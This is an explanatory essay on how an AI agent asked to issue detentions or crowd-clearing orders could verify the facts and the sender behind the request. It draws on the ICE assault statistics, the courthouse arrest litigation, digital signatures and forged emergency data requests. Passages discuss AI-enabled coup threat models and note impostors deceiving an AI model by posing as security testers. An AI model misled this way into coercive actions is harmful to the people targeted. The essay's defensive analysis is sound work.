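# Checking the factual claims behind a request for a coercive measure

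## The request and what the AI can see of it

A coercive measure is an act by which an authority restricts someone's liberty, property or assembly, such as detaining a person, seizing a building or ordering a crowd to disperse. Governments justify these measures with factual claims, for example that the person is dangerous or the crowd is throwing stones. Officials, courts and journalists have long checked such claims, mostly by visiting places, asking people or reading files. An AI system asked to prepare or issue the measure may be unable to do any of this. It has the request, any attachments, and sometimes a search tool or a database.

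In an invented case, a regional security office writes to an AI agent, an AI system that can take actions such as filing an order as well as produce text. The office asks for a 14-day detention order for a person it identifies as R.M., who it says is planning an attack. It also asks the agent to requisition a sports hall to hold 3,000 detainees and to issue an order clearing the central square, where it says a protest is violent. It attaches a photograph of a burning car beside a crowd and a one-page intelligence memo, in which an unnamed analyst cites "a reliable source" for the attack plan. The package carries a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key signed this exact content. The signature helps the agent check who sent the request, but not whether R.M. is planning an attack.

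The office is the requester, and each statement of fact it offers to justify a measure is a supporting claim. The photograph and the memo are exhibits.

### A legal test and a factual question

A competent model can often judge whether the alleged facts, if true, would legally justify the measure. Suppose the local law allows 14 days' detention on reasonable grounds to believe that someone is preparing an attack. The agent can compare the memo with the statute and correctly conclude that the office may detain a person who is doing what the analyst describes. But this conclusion applies to R.M. only if the analyst is right, and the legal analysis doesn't establish that. The danger is that an AI will do the legal analysis well and then issue the order as though it had also checked the facts.

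Sometimes the agent can decline on legal grounds alone. If no law lets a security office turn a sports hall into a detention site, the agent does not need to find out how many detainees there are.

An arrest in New York shows how the two questions differ. On 18 May 2026 the federal judge P. Kevin Castel, in *African Communities Together v. Lyons* (2026), restored a 2021 policy at three immigration courthouses in Manhattan. The policy limited arrests there by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation, to narrow circumstances, such as a national security threat, an imminent risk of violence or the hot pursuit of someone who threatens public safety. The next day ICE agents arrested a 21-year-old Honduran man at one of the three courthouses, straight after his hearing. His lawyers said he had no criminal convictions. The Department of Homeland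 Security, which oversees ICE, denied breaking the order and asserted that he was a gang member, according to The Standing's *ICE arrests a man in a Manhattan immigration court* (2026). He was free within hours, after legal aid lawyers challenged the detention in court.

Anyone could read the exceptions in the order. Gang membership is not named among them, so the department would also have needed to show that membership made him a threat of a listed kind. People can argue that legal point from the text, but they could not learn from the order whether he belonged to a gang.

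### Why the wording settles so little

The security office could send the same memo, word for word, in two very different situations. In one, an informant with a long record of accurate reports has described R.M. buying chemicals. In the other, R.M. is organising the protest in the square, and the head of the office wants R.M. out of the way until after an election. A dishonest office knows what a genuine memo looks like because it also writes genuine ones, and it can change the name on an old memo or have a language model draft a new one. An honest memo can also look less credible than a false one, because an officer writing at three in the morning can leave gaps and typing errors that a patient liar would avoid.

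Two quantities from probability theory make this more exact. The base rate is how often claims of this kind are true before anything is known about the particular case. If 50 of the last 1,000 people whom the office described as planning an attack really were planning one, the base rate is 5%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a photograph of a burning car accompanies 60% of true reports of a violent protest and 20% of false ones, the photograph has a likelihood ratio of 3. (Both sets of numbers are made up. Real security offices rarely publish how their warnings turned out, which is a problem in itself.)

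If an honest office and a lying one would have written a memo in the same words, the memo has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent's estimate stays at the base rate however carefully it reads the memo. In practice the ratio is probably somewhat above 1, because some liars are careless. The size of the ratio depends on who might be lying and how much effort they would make.

### Four ways a claim misleads

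So far we have assumed that the false memo is a lie, and that the office knows R.M. is planning nothing. A lie may come with a fabrication, which is evidence that someone made or altered to support a claim they know is false or unsupported. But a memo can also mislead when no one has lied.

The request can contain an honest mistake. For example, the analyst might look up the wrong R.M., someone with the same name and a similar date of birth, and believe the result.

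A request can contain an error that grew as information passed from one person to the next. An informant tells a police handler that R.M. was "angry enough to do something". The handler writes that R.M. has expressed an intention to act. The analyst, who never met the informant, writes that R.M. is planning an attack. Nobody has lied, and the analyst is sincere and may well be careful.

A request can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. R.M. did buy chemicals, but the analyst left out that R.M. runs a swimming pool. The car in the photograph did burn, but the request leaves out that this happened three streets from the square.

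These call for different checks. Looking for a motive or signs of deceit may expose a lie, but it won't catch the rest, because they involve no deceit. To catch a mistaken identity, someone has to return to the original record. To catch an error in a chain, someone has to trace the claim back past the person vouching for it. Omissions are hard to catch because each sentence passes when checked on its own, so someone has to think to ask what is missing.

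The same courthouse litigation contains an unusually well-documented chain of this kind. From spring 2025, ICE agents arrested people in the corridors of immigration courts after their hearings. Two nonprofit groups sued, and US Justice Department lawyers defended the arrests with an ICE memorandum of 27 May 2025 that allowed arrests "in or near courthouses". In September 2025, Castel declined to suspend the policy, on the premise that the memorandum covered immigration courts. On 24 March 2026, the lawyers wrote to withdraw parts of four briefs and statements they had made at oral argument. ICE had told them that morning that the memorandum did not apply to immigration courts and never had.

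When the Justice Department's lawyers asked ICE about the guidance, ICE specifically told them that it applied, and ICE's own counsel approved every brief before they filed it, Martínez-Beltrán (2026) reported in *DOJ admits ICE courthouse arrests relied on erroneous information*. In their letter, the lawyers attributed the mistake to an "agency attorney", according to CBS News' *Justice Department tells judge it incorrectly used ICE memo*. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the arrests had continued for months after the September ruling and that many of the people arrested had been detained hundreds of miles away.

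By January 2026, several briefs, an oral argument and a federal ruling were in agreement, but all of them relied on a single answer from one agency. They were not independent sources, because an independent source's report does not derive from the requester or from another source already counted.

In the May ruling, Castel found that ICE's March position, that immigration courts had never been covered, was itself "a recent invention". The 2025 memorandum referred to courthouses without excluding any, and the 2021 policy it replaced had expressly included immigration courts. If Castel is right, the lawyers relayed the agency's actual intention in 2025 and a false account of it in 2026. If ICE is right, the 2025 account was the false one. Either way, the department passed on false information from the agency, and the correction shared the original's weakness of relying on a single source. Sundaram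 (2026) reported in *US judge in NY indefinitely blocks ICE from making arrests* that Castel vacated the policy for immigration courthouses altogether on 30 September 2026.

### Three positions the AI may be in

How far up such a chain the agent can go depends on how the office has deployed it. It may have only the text and attachments, it may also have web search, or it may run inside the agency with access to its databases.

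| Position | R.M. is planning an attack | The protest is violent | The hall is needed for 3,000 | Who controls what the AI sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Contradictions within the memo | Whether the photograph fits the description | Whether the figures make sense together | The requester, and whoever wrote the AI's instructions |
| Web search | Almost nothing: attack plans are rarely public | News reports, live video, posts from the square | The hall's size and owner, reports of mass arrests | Publishers, the search company, whoever configured the tool |
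| Inside the agency | The case file and the report behind the memo | Dispatch logs, injury reports, camera feeds | Custody counts and free cells | The agency, which is often also the requester |

The agent can find some problems from the text of a request alone. The office has named one person and asked for space for 3,000, and the agent can see without a database that the request makes no supporting claim about the other 2,999. But if a requester notices that gap and adds a paragraph to fill it, the agent can't tell from the text whether the paragraph is true. Its training can't help it judge this afternoon's protest either, because the protest happened after the training ended.

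Web search can find accounts by people the office does not employ, which can help a great deal in checking the claims about the square but much less with those about R.M. A search may also return the office's own press release, reprinted by four newspapers, and in a country where the government directs the press there may be little else to find.

The agent inside the agency can see the most, but it is also the least protected against being deceived by the agency. It can open the file on R.M. and find the informant's actual words, which would show how "angry" became "planning". But if the office is lying, someone there may have written the file as well as the memo. The agency also decides which tables the agent may query and what they are called. A tool labeled "national threat database" could be a spreadsheet someone made that morning, and the agent might have no way to tell.

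The courthouse case gives a rough test of all three. Suppose that in October 2025 someone had asked an AI whether ICE's guidance covered immigration courts. With text only, the AI would have had the government's brief, which relied on the guidance. With web search, it could also have found the memorandum, which was worded to cover courthouses in general, and a court ruling that took the same view. Inside the agency, it could have asked ICE's counsel, as the department's lawyers did, and counsel would have said yes. Five months later, the agency said that the guidance did not cover immigration courts. More access would have made the AI more confident without giving it any source that could contradict the agency.

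### Why it matters who has to be convinced

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police and civil servants. A leader had to persuade those people, and they could refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would let a small group go ahead without them. Among other remedies, the report proposes that developers and governments set rules that stop AI systems from assisting a coup.

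Developers have started writing rules of this sort. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". It says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The comparison is a good one, except that the soldier can see whether the protesters are peaceful, while the agent has a photograph of a car. The document acknowledges elsewhere that Claude often cannot verify whom it is dealing with or see the wider situation.

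OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes preventing serious harm to users or others among its goals. Much of it concerns whose instructions count. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that the model gives priority to the higher one in a conflict, so a hard safety boundary outranks a user's request for help making a bomb. This ranking cannot establish whether a claim supporting an instruction is true, and a requester with every right to give orders can still be wrong about R.M. The danger of the bomb request is also clear from its wording, unlike that of the office's request. The October 2025 version names persecution among the harms that models should never facilitate, but whether the order against R.M. is persecution or ordinary policing depends on which version of the office made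 the request.

Any one human official seems never to have been much of a barrier, and plenty have obeyed. The government's account of the courthouse guidance went through agency counsel, Justice Department lawyers and a judge, and the March letter came six months after the ruling that relied on that account. But a large number of officials had separate views of the situation. The commander at the square, the caretaker of the sports hall and the jailer who counts the beds each see something the others do not, and a false story has to get past all of them. A thousand copies of one model reading the same memo provide only one view. If the agent refuses, the office can also rewrite the memo and try again within a few minutes.

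It is still unsafe for the agent to refuse every request it cannot confirm. If the office is honest, R.M. has the chemicals, and the officer who wrote a hurried memo at three in the morning needs an answer before R.M. uses them.

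## Breaking a justification into claims that can be checked

Suppose the security office adds a covering letter to its package: "Rioters in the central square threw stones at police at 21:10 and burned a car. R.M., who has bought chemicals, will attack within days. The cells are full, and we expect 3,000 arrests."

The agent can list the letter's claims and look for evidence on each one separately, because some may be true and others false. For example, people may have thrown stones while R.M. was at home planning nothing.

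### From a letter to a list

The agent first sorts the statements into observations, characterisations and predictions. An observation is something that a person or camera there could have recorded, such as stones flying at 21:10. A characterisation, such as "rioters", labels observations. Whether the label fits depends partly on what people did and partly on what the word means. If the local law defines a riot as twelve or more people using violence together, the agent can look for evidence that at least twelve people did so. If the office is using the word loosely, the word adds no information beyond the reports of the stones and the car.

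Nobody can confirm tonight that R.M. will attack on Thursday, so the agent has to look for present facts behind the prediction, such as a target or a weapon. The memo's claim that R.M. "is planning an attack" is harder to classify, because it is worded as an observation but describes an intention, which nobody can observe directly. The underlying observation is what the informant saw or heard, and the office hasn't supplied it.

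Next, the agent notes what each statement leaves out: who, where, when, how many, and compared with what. "Rioters threw stones" is true if three people in a crowd of 4,000 did so, and also if 300 in a crowd of 400 did. "The cells are full" might refer only to the six cells at the nearest police station. A language model can easily fill such gaps with plausible details and end up checking a claim the office never made. It should leave the gaps open and ask the office for the missing details.

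For each claim, the agent asks what record would exist if the claim were true, who outside the office would hold it, and how soon. A car on fire beside a crowd usually brings a fire engine, so the fire service should have a log entry within minutes. Stones that injure officers lead to ambulance calls, and later to hospital records. A missing record counts against a claim only once the record ought to exist. If no hospital has treated an officer by 21:20, that means very little, but it means more the next morning. For some claims, no outsider would hold a record. The agent should write that down, since otherwise it may search for an hour and report that it found nothing to contradict the office.

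Finally, the agent marks the claims that each measure depends on. It can find them by crossing out a claim and checking whether the measure would still be justified. Without the burned car, the office could still argue for clearing the square because of the stones. Without the attack, it has no grounds for detaining R.M., assuming that anyone may buy the chemicals. A measure can also depend on something the letter leaves out. The office wants to clear the square now, but it has described only what happened at 21:10, so the agent adds a claim that the violence is continuing.

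| Claim | Kind | What is missing | Record outside the office, and how soon | Measure that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People threw stones at police at 21:10 | Observation | How many people, how many injuries | Bystanders' video, in minutes; ambulance calls, the same night | Clearing the square |
| They burned a car | Observation | Where, when, who lit it | Fire service log, in minutes | None on its own |
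| The crowd is rioting | Characterisation | What share of the crowd, by what definition | Video from several positions, in minutes | Clearing the square |
| The violence is continuing (unstated) | Observation | Everything | Live video, reporters at the square, at once | Clearing the square |
| R.M. bought chemicals | Observation | Which ones, how much, for what use | The seller's receipt, in a day or so | None on its own |
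| R.M. will attack within days | Prediction | Target, means, what the source saw or heard | Possibly none | Detaining R.M. |
| The cells are full | Observation | Which cells, counted when | The prison service's count, the same day | Taking the hall |
| The office expects 3,000 arrests | Prediction | Of whom, and on what grounds | None yet; crowd size and past arrests give a rough ceiling | Taking the hall |

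The claims about the car and the chemicals are among the easiest to check, but no measure depends on either alone. If the agent has time for only a few checks, it should find out whether the square is violent now and ask what the source actually reported about R.M.

### Assaults "up more than 1,000%"

In 2025 the US government justified several measures with one statistic, a claimed rise of more than 1,000% in assaults on ICE officers. Officials cited it to defend agents' use of masks and aggressive tactics against protesters. Colorado Public Radio's *Claims of huge rise in assaults against ICE drive responses* (2025) reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi relied on it in a September memo. The Department of Justice (2025) summarised the memo as telling officers to defend ICE facilities, "specifically in Portland and Chicago".

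The figure had climbed quickly. In March, ICE claimed a 300% increase and declined to explain the calculation to The Washington Times (2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) put the rise at 413% in June and at 500% a week later. The claimed figure was 700% by 8 July and 830% a week later. In early August the head of ICE said on television that it was more than 1,000%. Colorado Public Radio asked repeatedly for the underlying data, but DHS declined to say where the numbers came from or how it had calculated the increase. In September a presidential order did specify that the comparison was with the same period a year earlier.

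The claim includes a characterisation, "assault", as well as a count. *Attacks on ICE up 1,000%*, by the Los Angeles Times reporters Queally and Mejia, recounts that Gregory Bovino, a Border Patrol commander, testified at one trial that merely touching an agent "could be assault depending on the situation". The reporters read court records from five federal districts. In about 42% of the cases, people had allegedly shoved, spat on or flailed at officers, or thrown water bottles at them. Twenty-six incidents caused a serious injury or sent an officer for medical attention, including one in Portland where someone hit an ICE agent in the head with a rock. A percentage that counts the rock and a water bottle equally doesn't measure how dangerous the work has become.

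The larger gap was the baseline number of assaults, though DHS did give some outlets its counts. In July it gave a pair to Fox News, which printed them in *Dems are giving violent rioters 'a free pass'* (2025), and in late November it announced another pair, which Queally and Mejia reported. An earlier count came out through a lawsuit, in internal emails obtained by American Oversight, the watchdog group that published *What We Know About How ICE is Being Trained* (2026). The Independent's *ICE ignored increase in use of force reports among its agents* gave the corresponding percentage. The latest count is in *DHS Reports 1,600% Rise in Assaults on ICE* (2026), a news summary of a DHS release.

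| Period | Assaults counted | Comparison count | Rise | Assaults a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Jan to 20 Mar 2025 | 28 | about 5 (worked back from the percentage) | 460% | 14 | American Oversight; The Independent |
| 21 Jan to about 30 Jun 2025 | 79 | 10 | 690% | 15 | Fox News |
| 21 Jan to 21 Nov 2025 | 238 | 19 | 1,153% | 24 | Queally and Mejia |
| 20 Jan to 31 Dec 2025 | 275 | 19 | 1,347% | 24 | Fox News |
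| 20 Jan 2025 to 20 Sep 2026 | 647 | 37 | 1,649% | 32 | *DHS Reports 1,600% Rise in Assaults on ICE* |

The percentages are arithmetically correct, but they are very sensitive to the small comparison counts. If ICE had recorded 38 assaults in the 2024 period instead of 19, the same 238 would have been a rise of 526%. DHS also gave 19 as the count both up to 21 November 2024 and up to the end of December. Either nobody assaulted an ICE officer in the last 40 days of 2024, or DHS extended only one side of the comparison.

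In September 2026 DHS also changed the comparison period. The first four rows compare with 2024, but the last compares with January 2021 to September 2022, the start of the Biden administration. A comparison with the previous year would have shown a much smaller rise, because the 2025 count was already high. Subtracting the 2025 total from the latest one leaves 372 assaults in less than nine months of 2026, or about 43 a month. If DHS counted the same way in both years, the monthly rate rose by a bit under 80% from 2025. That increase is nearly as large, in assaults per month, as the one DHS had described as more than 1,000%.

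### What court filings could test

ICE did not publish the reports its officers file. For most assaults, the best record outside the agency is a criminal charge, which may take weeks to appear. Colorado Public Radio searched federal court records and found that charges of assault on federal officers had risen by about 25% up to mid-September 2025, compared with the same period in 2024. *White House claims "more than 1,000%" rise in assaults on ICE agents* (Sherry and Markus, 2025) reported the result to a national audience on NPR. Queally and Mejia counted 163 cases in their five districts between 21 January and 21 November 2025, up 26% from 129 a year earlier.

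The reporters and DHS counted different things, so the reporters' figures don't establish that the true rise was about 25% or that DHS exaggerated it fortyfold. Both newsrooms counted charges involving officers of every federal agency, and ICE or Border Patrol agents were the alleged victims in only about 60% of the Los Angeles Times cases. The 2024 total also included people whom prosecutors in Washington had charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

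The 26% increase includes a much larger one in Los Angeles, the city with the largest protests. Prosecutors there charged 71 people with assaulting federal officers in 2025, compared with nine such cases filed in 2024. If those figures cover roughly the same dates as the totals, cases in the other four districts fell from about 120 to 92, probably in part because the Capitol prosecutions ended.

The number of charges depends on prosecutors' decisions as well as on the number of assaults. Scott Mechkowski, a former deputy director of ICE's New York field office, told Colorado Public Radio that officers often got bitten or punched and that prosecutors told them it was part of the job. If that response was common, charges would have missed most assaults in 2024. Prosecutors' approach then seems to have changed. In one of the emails from early 2025, an ICE unit chief suggested training that would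 "drive more prosecutions", and Bondi told prosecutors in September to give priority to cases of interference with ICE. Charges could therefore have risen without any increase in violence, or there could have been few extra charges despite a large increase in violence.

A charge is also only an accusation. By July 2026 the New York Times had examined close to 550 such cases, of which 459 had ended. In 213 of those, juries acquitted, judges threw out the charges or prosecutors dropped them, according to Walker (2026), in *DOJ’s Attempts to Charge People With Assaulting Immigration Agents are Falling Apart*. The 213 accusations were not necessarily all false. Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said his office sometimes dismisses a case to give agents more time to collect evidence, and can bring it back later.

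The critics also made a mistake because the comparison count was missing. Colorado Public Radio argued that a 1,000% increase would require thousands of assaults that never led to charges, and so did Sherry and Markus. The earlier period had 19 assaults, so a 1,000% increase requires 209 in total.

Figures published in 2026 come closer to the original claim because they cover ICE alone and count cases whether or not prosecutors went on to file charges. Sytsma and Schwellenbach, in *DHS assault cases spiked to a record high*, used Justice Department records of cases that agencies had sent to prosecutors. In the 2024 fiscal year, ICE sent 28 cases in which the main proposed charge was assaulting or impeding an officer. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent 126, a rise of 350%. But these figures include people accused only of impeding officers, and they still reflect ICE's own view of what happened.

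DHS stood by its numbers. A spokesperson told Sytsma and Schwellenbach that more referrals were no surprise given a "massive increase in violence and threats", and said assaults had risen 1,300%. DHS had earlier told Fox News that its count was probably too low because some reports had not come in yet. When Queally and Mejia asked for a complete list of the alleged assaults, DHS ignored the request, though a spokesperson gave examples of serious attacks. DHS could evidently publish regular counts, since Deseret News (2025) quoted monthly assault figures from Customs and Border Protection, which is part of DHS.

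Reported assaults on ICE officers probably rose several times over in 2025. The figures of 19 and 238 imply a twelvefold rise, but only DHS has seen the list needed to check it. The totals also do not show how much riskier each arrest became. The Washington Times reported that in late February 2025 ICE was arresting people at about two and a half times the previous year's rate. If that pace held until 20 March, the increase from 5 assaults to 28 means that assaults per arrest slightly more than doubled.

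### True claims around an unsupported one

Suppose that by the next morning the agent has confirmed the stones, the car, the chemicals and the full cells, which are half its list, and found nothing false. It still knows no more about the alleged attack than it did when the letter arrived, and the detention order depends on the attack. The confirmed claims make the request look well supported and may even do harm, because someone who has seen the office proved right four times is likely to trust it on the fifth claim. A dishonest office can exploit this by burying the claim that matters among many true details that are easy to check, such as R.M.'s address.

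The assault statistics could mislead in the same way at two levels. DHS answered one of Colorado Public Radio's requests for data with press releases about 12 cases. All 12 accounts could be accurate and the claimed 1,000% increase still wrong, because a dozen incidents are compatible with almost any trend. The increase could also be real without justifying extra officers in Portland and Chicago. Whether they were justified depended on conditions at particular buildings there, which judges examined separately in the Portland and Broadview cases.

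Language models are already good at the mechanical part of this work. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), Metropolitansky and Larson describe Claimify, which uses a language model to discard sentences with nothing to verify, set aside those too ambiguous to interpret, and split the rest into claims that make sense on their own. They found that 99% of the extracted claims followed from the sentence they came from. This measures faithfulness to the text, so "assaults on ICE officers rose by more than 1,000%" would pass whether or not it was true. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that splitting can make verification less accurate when the errors it introduces outweigh the benefit of simpler claims.

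Neither paper tests whether a model can pick out the claim that a decision depends on. Some common scoring methods, by design, don't account for which claim that is. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, rates a text by the percentage of its claims that a reference source supports. If the agent rated the office's request this way and confirmed everything except the attack, the request would score 88%. The agent should instead report on each measure separately, and state that the only evidence of an attack supporting the detention order is the office's own memo.

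## Checking who sent the request

The case for detaining R.M. depends on a memo that only the security office vouches for, so the agent needs to know whether the memo came from the office. The digital signature is the best evidence of that in the package.

### How a digital signature works

The office's software first generates a key pair, which consists of a private key that the office keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. A person with the public key can check signatures made with the private key, but can't feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

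To sign the package, the software first computes a hash, a number of fixed length derived from the whole content. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025), which sets technical rules for exchanging electronic evidence, a hash function should not let anyone work back from the hash to the content or find two different contents with the same hash. If someone changes "R.M." to "R.N." in the memo, the hash changes completely. After computing the hash, the software combines it with the private key to produce the signature.

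RSA, a widely used signature method, works with remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the package is 4. The office raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To verify it, the agent cubes 16, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the hash that the agent computes from the package it received. If someone had altered the memo on the way, the agent's hash would be a different number and the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone can find the private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real keys typically replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

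A valid signature shows that someone with the matching private key signed the package, but not whose key it is. To establish that, the agent needs a certificate, which states who owns a public key and is issued by a certification authority, an organisation the agent already trusts. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, and the agent verifies that signature in the same way. If a thief copies the office's private key, the office can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, and the authority then publishes the revocation. A signature made with the stolen key still passes verification, so the agent has to look up whether the certificate has been revoked, although this can't reveal a theft that nobody has noticed.

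A language model can't verify a digital signature by reading the package, because anyone can type the words "digitally signed by the Regional Security Office". The agent has to run verification software, and it needs a list of trusted authorities that did not come with the request. If it has only the text, it is relying on whoever tells it that the signature is valid.

### What a valid signature leaves open

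A valid signature proves that this exact content was signed with a particular key. The key may have been stolen, or the signer may lack authority for the measure. For example, a clerk may have a genuine certificate but no power to detain anyone, and the head of the office may have the power to detain R.M. but not to take over a sports hall. Certificates usually identify people without listing their powers, so the agent has to look those up in the law or an official register.

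The content can also be false. The signature covers the photograph of the burning car, but shows only that the office attached it. A camera that signs its own pictures provides a different kind of evidence. The signature also doesn't make the memo a sworn statement, which its author could be prosecuted for falsifying.

Suppose that before checking the signature, the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that an impostor sent the package, and that impostors' claims are never true. If the office is right about attack plans 5% of the time, the chance that R.M. is planning an attack is 4%. A valid signature almost rules out an impostor, but it raises that chance only to about 5%. The Justice Department's briefs on courthouse arrests were genuine filings by authorised lawyers, and the department later withdrew parts of them as wrong.

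The signature is still worth checking, because a failed check can save the agent a lot of work. If the hash doesn't match, someone has changed the package since it was signed, and the agent should stop and ask for a new copy. An expired certificate is weaker evidence of fraud, because the office may have forgotten to renew it.

### Forged emergencies

Technology companies have faced a version of the agent's problem for years. US police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a user's data from a company, but if a life is at risk, they can send an emergency data request, which needs no court-approved document. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that criminals were forging these requests, often from hijacked police email accounts, and claiming that people would suffer or die unless the company answered at once.

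One forged request, sent earlier that year, asked the messaging platform Discord for the internet address history of accounts linked to an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord complied. It later explained that it had confirmed the request came from a genuine law enforcement account, but that a "malicious actor" had taken over the account. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* cites Bloomberg reporting that Apple and Meta had also complied with forged requests.

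The forgers did not need much money or experience. KrebsOnSecurity found that in April 2021 a British 14-year-old was advertising the service at $100 to $250 a request. Some forgers didn't need a police account. 404 Media reported that Verizon gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who had written from ProtonMail, a public email service. He then drove with a knife to where he thought the victim lived.

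The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated 4 November, warned that the trade was growing. One seller claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Another offered buyers real stolen subpoenas to help them pose as officers. The notice also describes a forger who sent PayPal a fake request under a legal assistance treaty, citing a child trafficking investigation and supplying a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused the request, but the notice doesn't explain how PayPal detected the forgery.

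The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited are ones the sender would use. A foreign police force, for example, is unlikely to paste in passages of the US Code. An AI can do these checks in seconds, but they only catch careless forgers, since a stolen subpoena already has the right citations. The FBI also recommended contacting the sender and the originating authority about suspicious requests, which is a much better test.

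In 2025 a hacker who calls himself Exempt told Wired that his group had obtained a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address from Charter Communications, a US internet provider, after he posed as a Florida police officer with an emergency. "This took all of 20 minutes," he said, according to TechSpot's summary of his account. He said the group had sent up to 500 forged requests and earned over $18,000 in August alone, though he sells the service and has reason to exaggerate. Charter declined to comment. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, whose officers the group impersonated, called the impersonation "definitely concerning".

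Impostors can deceive AI models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had got help from one by posing as legitimate security testers.

### Lookalike addresses and hijacked accounts

For the Charter request, Exempt's group registered an internet domain that matched the Jacksonville sheriff's except that it ended in .us instead of .org. Authentication stops this trick only if the recipient has a separate record that the sheriff uses .org. The group owned the .us domain, so it could have obtained a valid certificate for it and signed every email. Software that checks only whether a message came from the domain it names would have passed the request.

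Such records are hard to keep. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and their addresses can end in .gov, .us, .org or .com. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that there is "no validated master list" of people entitled to make emergency requests, and that any such list would change all the time.

A request from a hijacked account passes even a perfect address check, as one did at Discord. A hacker interviewed by KrebsOnSecurity said that some forgers try passwords that officers have used on other, breached sites, while others break into an agency's website and use that access to create new agency email accounts. Hijacking an account takes more work than registering a lookalike domain, but TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech* describes it as more effective because the requests look much more legitimate.

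Digital signatures help against hijacking if the key is separate from the account, for example on a smart card that the officer has to insert. If the email program signs everything automatically, whoever takes over the account can sign as well. Exempt's group also sometimes works with police who let it use their email in return for a share of the profits, according to AppleInsider's *Hackers posed as law enforcement to gain private Apple account data*. A separate key doesn't prevent this, because the officer can provide the smart card too.

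### What each remedy stops, and how long it takes

The obvious remedies differ most in how they handle hijacked accounts and dishonest officials. The times below are rough guesses.

| Remedy | Lookalike address | Hijacked account | Dishonest official | Delay in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified portal | Stops it | Stops it only if the account behaves unusually | Does not stop it | Almost none for an enrolled officer; hours or days for anyone else |
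| Call back to an independently found number | Stops it | Usually stops it | Does not stop it if that official answers | Minutes, if someone picks up |
| Second signatory | Stops it, if the recipient knows who may sign | Stops it unless the attacker controls both accounts | Stops one acting alone | Minutes to hours |
| Signed court order | Stops it | Stops it unless the judge is deceived too | Stops it only if the judge sees through the lie | Hours, or less with a judge on call |

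A verified portal is a website that accepts requests only from officers whose identity someone has already checked. Kodex, a company that builds portals, also monitors accounts for unusual behaviour. TechSpot reported that Exempt said his group had sent requests through Kodex from hijacked police accounts before being locked out. Portals also achieve little while companies still accept requests in easier ways. Kodex reviewed a public directory of more than 700 companies and found that over 80% still accepted requests by email. Kodex has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells portals, but the Charter case makes the figure plausible.

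With a call back, the recipient phones the agency and asks whether it sent the request. The recipient has to place the call itself, because callers can fake the number they appear to be calling from, but doing so does not redirect calls made to the real number. Exempt's group faked the Jacksonville sheriff's number. German impostors phoned police stations from a false number, claimed that their own station was having technical problems, and obtained people's personal details, according to heise online's *Targeting user data*.

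The phone number also has to come from somewhere other than the request. Wired obtained a recording of an Amazon employee phoning to confirm an emailed request from the group, presumably on a number the group had supplied. Amazon says it noticed irregularities and blocked the impostor. The agency's website is not entirely safe either, because some forgers start by breaking into it. A number the recipient saved months earlier is better, and so is the switchboard of a larger agency that can transfer the call. The recipient should ask for the duty supervisor as well as the officer named in the request, in case the officer is involved in the fraud.

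A second signatory is another official who must approve the measure with a separate key. This requirement stops a thief who controls only one account, or a single officer who is selling access. It doesn't stop a head of office who can order a subordinate to sign. The second official may also be honest but know nothing about R.M. beyond what is in the memo. Both signatures then rely on the same source, so the agent should ask what the second official checked.

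In July 2021 a bipartisan group of US senators proposed the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, which would make federal, state and tribal courts digitally sign orders that authorise surveillance, seize internet domains or remove online content. Forgers had been pasting judges' signatures onto fake orders, the senators said, and a digital signature can't be copied from one document to another. The bill would not stop counterfeit emergency requests, although Route Fifty described it as a way to combat them, because a forger who claims that there is no time to find a judge doesn't need a court order.

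The agent can do much of this while it drafts the detention order. Before issuing the order, it can call the office's duty desk, or ask a person to call if it can't, and request the second official's approval. If the emergency is real, the office has good reason to answer quickly. A few minutes' delay could matter if an attack is imminent, but the order would hold R.M. for 14 days.

### European orders that the recipient can barely question

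The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, combines several of these remedies in one system. It allows an authority in one EU country to order a service provider in another to produce or preserve a user's data. It has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark.

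Police generally can't issue these orders alone. Under the text published by Lexaris, a judge or prosecutor must approve an order for basic subscriber details, and only a judge or court can approve one for the content of messages. The authority that issues or validates the order then signs a certificate for the provider and certifies that its content is accurate. A certificate sent through the EU's shared computer system must carry a "qualified" electronic signature or seal, the grade with the strongest legal standing in EU law. Someone who takes over a police email account would therefore still need a judge or prosecutor to approve the order.

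In an emergency, police can sometimes demand subscriber details first and seek approval within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, the police must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. This is a reasonable compromise for a phone number, but it would be a poor one for R.M., because two days of detention can't be reversed.

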